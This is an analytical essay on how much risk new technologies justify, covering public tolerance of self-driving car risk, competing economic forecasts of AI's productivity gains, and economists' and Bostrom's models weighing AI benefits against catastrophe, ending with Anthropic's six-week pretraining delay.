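Surveys suggest that most people would reject a car that was only 10% safer than a human driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about human-driven cars and others about self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

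Being four to five times as safe as human drivers means causing 75 to 80% fewer deaths or injuries, which is close to the middle one of RAND's three thresholds. Waymo's injury rate is between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate it uses for comparison, so it would meet the tolerable level for injuries, but it is far from a hundredfold reduction.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly high safety demands in three studies with 4,566 participants, and attributed them to distrust of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. Dread and omission bias, which also affect opinions on nuclear power, may add to the resistance. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the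 deaths that human drivers cause.

But a sober driver has good reason to want a car that is more than 10% safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the death rate for human drivers would be about 0.64 per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. A car 10% safer than average would have a rate of 0.98, so a sober driver who switched to it could face up to about 50% more risk. The true increase would be smaller, because drunk drivers also kill sober ones.

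The inputs Kalra and Groves list for their model do not distinguish careful drivers from careless ones, which weakens the case for the 10% rule. A car slightly safer than average could increase deaths at the start if careful drivers bought it first, but it would save many more lives than the model predicts if drunk drivers did.

People also oppose driverless cars for reasons other than safety. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed public comments to a California regulator about paid driverless rides in San Francisco. Commenters worried about lost jobs and about cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, and better crash figures would not ease either worry.

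What people do may also differ from what they tell a survey. In 2019 three in four Americans told the motoring organisation AAA they were afraid of fully self-driving cars, according to a research summary by WTSC, Washington State's traffic safety commission. By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported. This shows there is a market, but Waymo's passengers are probably among the least afraid, so it doesn't show that most people have changed their minds.

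### When an early failure costs more than waiting

Kalra and Groves had reservations about the 10% rule. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths over time than anything else, so the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly safer than human drivers and nearly perfect. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar point about research on how the cars should behave in a crash. Such research might delay the cars while people die on the roads, but the public may lose trust in cars that behave in ways it finds unacceptable.

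Suppose, in the simplified model, that an early crash leads governments to ban driverless cars for 15 years, after which cars that are 90% safer begin to spread. That would save about 440,000 lives over 50 years, compared with about 320,000 from waiting 20 years to allow the cars. Allowing them at once would therefore be better than waiting 20 years, even if a ban were certain to follow.

The comparison with a five-year wait is closer. Five years of testing that saved 720,000 lives and removed all risk of a ban would be better than allowing the cars at once if the chance of an early ban was above about 30%. Testing would not remove the whole risk, so the true break-even chance is higher. The possibility of a backlash is therefore a good argument for a short delay that makes the cars much safer, but a poor one for waiting decades until they are nearly perfect.

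So far, American backlashes have damaged companies more than the industry. Teoh and colleagues note that the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down driverless programmes. Yet Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, even though California suspended Cruise during that period. Regulators and passengers distinguished between operators, which did not always happen with reactors after Fukushima.

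Two crashes are a small sample, and each injured or killed one person. A software fault or cyberattack that made many cars crash on the same day would be a much harder test for regulators, because they would have less reason to treat the failure as one company's mistake.

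## Forecasts of what AI will add to the economy

Researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers because both do the same job on the same streets. AI as a whole has too many uses, from homework to drug research, for such a comparison, so estimates of its benefits come from models of the economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. By 2035, the lowest and highest forecasts of American output differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars, about eight times the world's current annual output.

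### The task formula

Many economists start from a formula that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, used in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It treats the economy as a long list of tasks. If a company spends a tenth of its budget on one task and AI makes that task 30% cheaper, the company's total costs fall by 3%. Adding up such savings across the economy gives roughly the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), a result economists call Hulten's theorem. The formula is

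TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs of three forecasts side by side. A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up, and worth automating if using AI, including setup, would cost less than paying a person. The labour share is an input because AI saves wages, which are only part of a task's cost.

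| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.80 (logarithm) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 14.4% in six years |

In Acemoglu's forecast, about 20% of the economy's work is exposed to AI, and using AI is profitable for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work, within ten years. AI cuts the labour cost of this work by 27%. Labour is 53.5% of the total cost, so the work becomes about 14.4% cheaper. Saving 14.4% on 4.6% of the economy raises productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

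The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published their estimate in the same year. In their forecast, AI takes on 30% of the work and makes it 22.8% cheaper, for a gain of 6.8%. Each of their inputs is at most three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply, so their forecast is ten times as large as his.

Acemoglu's inputs were reasonable in 2024, though some came from different settings. His 27% figure is the average of two experiments, one on customer-support agents and one on people doing writing tasks. His 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, but the AI used in office work is now mostly language models. He thought his result was probably too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he suggested 0.53% as a more realistic figure.

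The third and most recent forecast, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030 without assigning probabilities to them. It expresses the cost saving as a logarithm, so a value of 0.80 means that AI more than doubles productivity on the work it does. Its second input is the share of cases in which people use AI on a task, which differs slightly from the share worth automating. The simple formula is only approximate for changes this large. The full model gives a gain of 13.4% in the extreme scenario, compared with 0.7% in the modest scenario and 3.1% in the substantial one.

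In the extreme scenario, output would grow much more than TFP because high returns would attract investment. The capital stock would be 56% larger than without AI. Output would be 32% larger by 2030 and growing by about 15% a year.

The same inputs also determine the harm. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of workers in office and professional jobs are unemployed, and the group's total pay is 31% lower than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up this loss would take a transfer of about 9% of national output, compared with about 0.4% of Britain's output to restore the hand-loom weavers' 1820 pay in 1830. Total labour income in the extreme scenario is about the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, as in the harshest accounts of Engels' pause.

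### What economists can measure so far

Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from nearly the same measurements, taken around the middle of 2026.

They estimate that AI affects 14% of tasks, using records of what people do at work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This is probably too low, because they count a task only if many people use Claude for it, and they give half weight to uses where Claude only assists. They assume that people use AI in 10% of the cases where they do those tasks. The Census Bureau found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, but most of them used it for only a few tasks.

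Trials suggest that AI raises productivity by 35% to 57% on the work it does. With a labour share of 60%, these figures imply a total TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.38% since 2024. On American output of about $31 trillion, this is worth roughly $80 billion to $120 billion a year. TFP growth is normally about 1% a year and varies a good deal, so a gain of this size would hardly show in national statistics. A weak effect in 2026 is therefore consistent with all three scenarios.

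The gain per use is the least certain measurement. Researchers who studied conversations with Claude estimated that people do the work about five times as fast (a logarithmic gain of 1.6). That figure would raise the total gain so far to about 1.3%, but time saved in a conversation is not the same as time saved on a finished job, because someone may still have to check the work.

Economists can measure the labour share much better. It fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Using 53% instead of 60% would lower each forecast by only about an eighth.

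### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts savings on tasks that people already do, so it would have missed most of the value of the mobile telephone. This gap may be serious, because *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of American executives, found that firms' gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The executives also reported larger gains than their firms' figures showed, so they may have overestimated some of these benefits.

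The formula also leaves out faster research, which explains most of the difference between moderate forecasts and the highest ones. Korinek and colleagues include a small version of this effect. They assume that AI does not change the share of output a country spends on research, so an economy that AI makes 5% larger does 5% more research. This raises TFP growth from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. They do not allow for AI that improves AI, and they describe their estimate as a lower bound.

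Forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI can do the research itself. The number of researchers would then depend on how many computers companies build instead of on how many people become scientists. AI Frontiers gives an example in which growth is 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. It also compares Acemoglu's forecast, which it gives as 0.71%, with an earlier scenario of Korinek's in which output grows by 18% a year. Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years, so the yearly rates differ about 250-fold, not 25-fold as AI Frontiers reports.

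### Who publishes the forecasts

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios through the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They used Claude as a research assistant, and their measure of exposed tasks comes from Claude users. Anthropic benefits if investors expect AI to transform the economy. But the paper would do little to promote AI, because its highest-growth scenario also has mass unemployment and its modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast.

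Banks and consultancies can also gain business from optimistic forecasts. Goldman Sachs, which earns fees from financing investment, forecast in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. McKinsey, which advises companies on new technology, published an estimate of similar size. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, and one of them, Acemoglu, co-directs the MIT centre that compares his forecast with the others.

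Commercial interests can't explain most of the range of forecasts, because Acemoglu's result and Aghion and Bunel's differ tenfold, and all three are academics. The inputs are public, so a reader who distrusts a forecaster can adjust them and see how much the result changes.

### What forecasters expect

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that forecasts range widely mainly because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost any work people do), while most economists do not. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took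 about eight hours.

Participants first forecast the growth they expected, then forecast growth under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median forecasts, with the two groups of AI specialists combined, as in the paper.

| Group | Growth 2025–29, expected | Growth 2025–29, rapid AI progress | Growth 2045–49, expected | Growth 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
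|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Many explained their low growth forecasts by noting that electric power and computers took decades to raise productivity, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

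Karger and colleagues then divided the spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into its sources. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy, and 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects, whereas Tom Cunningham, an economist who compared published forecasts in 2025, had concluded that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

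The 0.3% depends partly on how little growth the economists expected from rapid progress. If two economists differ by 10 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress, and both think it would add about one point to growth, their growth forecasts differ by only 0.1 points. That is small compared with the overall standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If they thought rapid progress would add 13 points, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the same disagreement would move their forecasts 1.3 points apart. Cunningham may therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

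The survey has other limits. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and people who spend eight hours on a survey may not be typical. The growth question also came with a chart of past growth, which may have moved forecasts closer to the historical rate. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risks, paid for the study.

The results give little support to the idea that costs are easier to forecast than benefits, since economists were at least as divided about how many people would stop working as about how much richer the country would be. For 2050, disagreement about AI's effects made up 40% of the spread in their forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force, compared with 19% of the spread in their forecasts of growth.

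### Costs and gains in late 2026

In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve published a staff review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues. It found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply and that the use of AI was growing quickly, though most firms used it lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs were small and mixed, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers. Productivity growth had picked up, but mostly for reasons that came before generative AI. The economist Alex Imas took a different view in March, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national data were starting to show gains from AI.

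Higher prices are easier to see, and households pay them whether or not they use AI. Carollo and colleagues concluded that demand from data centres had raised the price of memory chips and other equipment enough to push up overall inflation. PBS's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (2026) reported that spending on data centres was likely to exceed $700 billion in 2026 and was also making electricity more expensive.

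National accounts also add a data centre to output in the year a company builds it, even if the company never finds enough customers for it. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) cites a study in which AI investment added 0.97 percentage points to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Early growth figures therefore include AI investment before it is clear whether it will pay off, which makes them a poor measure of AI's benefits.

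Cyberattacks are a more direct harm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins to computer systems in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these attacks probably involved AI, though nobody knows how many. AI can also help companies find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but regulators' counts don't include the attacks this prevents.

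The benefits to people who use AI at home are already large, but they are mostly missing from output figures. Many people pay nothing for AI services, so the demand-curve method that Hausman applied to mobile phones is hard to use. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson instead asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Based on about 82 million users, they estimated the total benefit for 2024 at $97 billion, about as much as the estimate above for AI's gains at work by mid-2026. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so $97 billion may be too high, but many more people have started using AI since 2024.

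Mathematical proofs are even harder to value. Carollo and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids move, which AI appears to have resolved. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution. Output figures include what the AI company spent on computers and staff, but they include almost nothing for the proof's value to other people, because a published proof is free to everyone. Some mathematics becomes useful decades later, as number theory did in encryption, and much of it never does. Nobody could have credibly estimated this benefit in advance, and nobody can now.

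### How quickly the gains could arrive

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a well-known case for rapid gains in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, but might take much longer. He expected it to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. He accepted that experiments, clinical trials and laws would slow AI down, but thought it would find ways around many of these obstacles over time. He also argued that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks.

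In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict much slower change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they allow for enormous effects but expect them to take decades. They argue that better AI models help the economy only after companies turn them into useful products and reorganise work around them, as factories did with electric motors. Progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

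The evidence from 2026 supports Amodei on AI's abilities. One of his tests for powerful AI was proving unsolved theorems, and AI has now done this. His forecast for medicine cannot be proved wrong yet, because the five to ten years it covers begin only when powerful AI exists. In May, AI Frontiers found no clear change in patents per researcher or in the time it takes to approve a drug.

The economic evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor better. Figures from Korinek and colleagues imply that AI did only about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for rapid progress in laboratories, so the proofs do not refute them. But a theory that predicts slow effects over decades will fit almost any weak result in its first few years.

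Both views may be right about different kinds of work. A computer can check a proof, and a mathematician needs nobody's permission to publish one, so better AI produced results in mathematics almost at once. A hospital has to test a new tool, train its staff and satisfy regulators before it can benefit from the tool. Criminals face few such delays, because they learn immediately whether a break-in has worked and need no one's approval. Some harms from AI may therefore arrive before its largest benefits, which is the timing part of the asymmetry claim. But people who use AI at home also gained early.

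The share of work that people do with AI should help settle the question. Korinek and colleagues' starting point and growth curves imply that by mid-2027 people would be using AI in about 12% of the cases where it could help in the modest scenario, 16% in the substantial one and 19% in the extreme one. Surveys may be too imprecise to separate those figures. By mid-2028 the shares would be about 15%, 24% and 33%, which should be far enough apart to tell slow adoption from fast. Rapid adoption alone would not prove Amodei's forecast right, because it also requires large gains per use and faster research.

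## Models that weigh AI's benefits against catastrophe

Even an accurate forecast of growth would not settle whether the growth is worth a risk of catastrophe. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and three teams of economists and a philosopher have tried using well-being, output or years of life. Their limits on acceptable risk differ enormously, mostly because they make different assumptions about what people stand to gain.

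### Growth against a risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long people should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his first example, consumption grows by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compared AI's extinction risk with its benefits by expressing both in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. That is roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. For each future year at stake, a 1% yearly risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, while faster growth adds 10%, so the AI is worth using. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and people should never use it. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but the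 model's conclusion depends on which one is used.

As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so eventually using the AI stops being worth the risk. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a *γ* of 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, Jones found that people should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a *γ* of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%.

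In a second model, people face the whole risk of extinction on the day they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

| *γ* | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

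With a *γ* of 2, an average American's well-being is 6 on Jones's scale, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Without other growth, that gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven. The limit is half that, 7.1%, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would slowly bring much of the same gain without the risk.

Longer life changes the result because each extra year is worth as much as the last, and a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of dying. Jones assumed that AI might cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. His formula implies that with a *γ* of 2 this alone would justify a risk of about 26%, even if growth stayed at 2%. Almost all of the 29% in the table therefore comes from medicine rather than wealth.

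The halved death rate is therefore the premise that most needs evidence, and there is none yet. Jones also left out work that makes AI safer, so people in his model can accept or refuse today's risk but cannot wait for it to fall. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option to pause. In 2025 he reported that an error in his code had hidden cases in which pausing was the best choice.

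The model also implies that people with different levels of consumption should disagree about how much risk to accept. With a *γ* of 2, somebody who consumes half as much as the average American would value a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. They should accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse. But a risk of human extinction falls on everyone, so any decision imposes one group's preference on the other.

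### Slow adoption while evidence accumulates

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied disasters that people would survive, such as mass unemployment or cyberattacks that disrupt many industries. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster damages every industry using the new technology, and some of them cannot switch back.

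Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In one worked example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Industries should therefore switch to AI gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up once people are fairly sure that none is coming.

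Surprisingly, the model implies that industries should switch more slowly when the new technology improves faster. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, every industry should have switched after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, this should take almost 60. The formula implies that by year 40, about 78% of industries should have switched in the slower case and only 30% in the faster one.

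Part of the reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume harm grows with capability, so a better technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other part is that delay loses relatively little of the technology's value when growth is fast. They discount the future at 4% a year. If output grows by 3.8% a year, each year's output has a present value only about 0.2% lower than the previous year's, so the first ten years account for about 2% of the new technology's total value. If output grows by 2.6% a year, those years account for about 13%.

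The result holds only if a disaster does more damage than the technology is worth in the industries it hits. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that where the harm is smaller, faster progress can justify faster adoption. They also start both technologies at the same productivity, so society loses almost nothing by waiting at first. With their other numbers unchanged, the safest industries should switch at once if the new technology is already more than 25% more productive than the old one.

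Private companies would move too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A government could tax each industry according to the harm its firms ignore. If it lacked the information to do that, it could use a much more targeted restriction than a general pause, barring the technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk was lower and letting other industries go ahead.

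The model's weakest premise is that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. It assumes they are just as likely to discover a potential disaster if no industry has adopted the technology as if all of them have. By contrast, a rare drug side effect may appear only after millions of people have taken the drug.

### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model in which wider use of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

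Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 3 if it turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If nobody learns anything about the risk, AI is worth using when the chance of harm is below one third. At a 40% chance, the expected result in one period is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2.

If full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can then stop, they will continue only in the 60% of cases where it is safe. Continuing is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.54, which outweighs the first period's expected loss of 0.20 and leaves a net gain of 0.34. Under these assumptions, early use is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 49%. A regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good may still be right to allow it for a while.

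If early users can't go back, the case for early use is weaker. Full use from the start is then best only if the chance of harm is below about 21%. Between 21% and about 37%, it is better to begin with part of the economy, which would be about 60% of it at a 30% chance of harm. With these numbers, the upper limits in Gans's January 2024 manuscript would be 90% instead of 49% and 42% instead of 37%, because one formula has a sign error and the other omits a comparison with never using AI.

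Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers find the harm without releasing the technology. He thinks it works best for products such as drugs and physical goods, which behave much the same after release as in the lab. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A school trial might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess and lowers their motivation, but miss the benefits of personal tutoring over several years.

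His own model assumes that wide use exposes harm quickly, which is sometimes false. Almost the whole United States used leaded petrol for decades before anyone measured what it did to children's intelligence. The model also assumes a second period in which people can respond, so it suits harms such as fraud or faulty hiring software much better than a catastrophe that nobody survives.

### A bet for people now alive

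The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cause human extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a calculation that often favours building it soon. The calculation counts only people alive today and measures both the benefits and the risks in years of life.

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Average life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises expected years of life when

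(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Even a 3% chance of survival yields 42 expected years, two more than doing without. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise prove fatal.

The 97% limit depends on how long people live and on whether they value distant years as much as near ones. His formulas give much lower limits when either assumption changes.

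| Life expectancy if all goes well | No discounting | Future years discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

A real decision-maker could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting loses the lives of people who die of other causes, but it lets researchers reduce the risk of extinction. The best time to launch is when the benefit of another year's safety work no longer exceeds the harm of another year's delay. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times for his basic model without discounting.

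| Risk of extinction if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 0 | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough when it improves very fast, so the longest waits fall in between. In the model, the best time to launch also comes while the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, the best time is when there is still a 19% chance that the AI would kill everyone.

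These short waits depend on a simplification. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. For a world of about eight billion people, that would mean about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. The figures differ because most people now alive are young and will die much later. For a delay of a few years, the actual death rate of about 0.8% is a better guide. Using it in his formula lowers the remaining risk at launch from 19% to about 6% and, for a 20% starting risk, raises the best wait from eight months to roughly a decade.

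Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can examine the finished system, so he recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models a decision-maker who runs safety tests and launches sooner if the system passes and later if it keeps failing.

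### Objections to the bet

Judging policies by total years of life would favor some that almost nobody would defend. Suppose 100 people each have 40 years left, for a total of 4,000. A treatment that was certain to kill 97 of them and give the other three 1,400 years each would raise the total to 4,200.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that everyone in his case takes the same gamble for their own benefit, whereas the treatment sacrifices some people for others. But if a lottery chose the three survivors, each person would face exactly the odds that his simplest model accepts, and most people would still refuse. Adding up life-years leaves out something they care about, such as how much worse it is to lose the life they have than to miss one they never expected.

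Bostrom accepts part of this point. He notes that few people would stake their remaining life on a coin toss to double it, so he gives later years less weight. But the adjustment he takes from health economics is mild. If the value of a life rises with its length raised to the power 0.74, as his figure implies, the limit in the simplest case falls only from 97% to about 93%. Someone who would refuse any gamble for 1,400 years of life with less than an even chance of winning is much more averse to risk than this adjustment assumes.

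In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the paper on other grounds. He objects that it ignores future generations, although many people alive today care about them. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations match what people want, and expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey on this question, and answers to such a strange question might not be stable.

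Häggström's strongest point is that a patient chooses whether to have risky surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would choose for everyone. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

Bostrom anticipates some of this criticism. He leaves future generations for later work, and says that people's interests differ and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He expects old, sick and poor people to favour an earlier launch because they have less to lose, and thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour it too. He argues that extra years keep their value in old age, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The result supports this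 view, but it also suggests that people are reluctant to trade the life they have for a better one.

None of this resolves the point about consent, because a calculation that a gamble is in people's interest does not give anyone the right to take it for them.

### Adding future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. Delay is then an enormous loss, because each year without advanced technology leaves vast resources in space unused. But extinction would lose the entire future, so even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

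If civilisation could last a billion years at a steady size, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth. That cut would justify waiting ten million years. On this view, the 170,000 people who die each day hardly affect the decision, and a policymaker should put safety far ahead of speed.

The weakest premise here is that people who may never exist count as much as people who already do, which many philosophers reject. The conclusion also requires that someone today can lower a risk that would otherwise destroy a very long future. If other dangers are likely to end civilisation within a few centuries anyway, there is much less to protect, and waiting a long time to build AI that could reduce those dangers might do harm.

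Giving future generations more weight does not always favour caution. When Jones did so by lowering the discount rate, his limit on acceptable risk fell towards zero for an AI that only made people richer. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit rose to 91%. In that model, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, so refusing AI means giving up most of the people who could have lived. In another example, where the number of births each year is fixed and AI doubles lifespans, the limit is 50%.

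The two approaches differ because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, whereas *Astronomical Waste* considers developing technology later, which keeps nearly all of the benefit. Whether a delay would end therefore matters more than how long it would last. Bostrom now worries that a pause could turn into a permanent ban, as each new group of decision-makers finds its own reason to wait.

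### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He explained that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. He added that he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

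Other companies can keep training models during those six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Suppose that six weeks of extra work on security and alignment postponed the benefits of superintelligence by two to three days. At 170,000 deaths a day, that delay would mean 340,000 to 510,000 more deaths if superintelligence could have prevented every death from its first day. This is an extreme upper limit, since new treatments take time to reach patients. It equals the expected number of deaths from about a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing everyone now alive. On that basis, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.005 percentage points. The extra work could plausibly do so, though nobody could measure such a small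 change.

If the whole industry had stopped for six weeks, the same calculation would give about seven million deaths and a break-even reduction of about 0.09 percentage points. The safety gain would probably be larger too, because every company would have the extra time. When only one company delays, the others keep working, which limits both the deaths from the delay and the safety gain.

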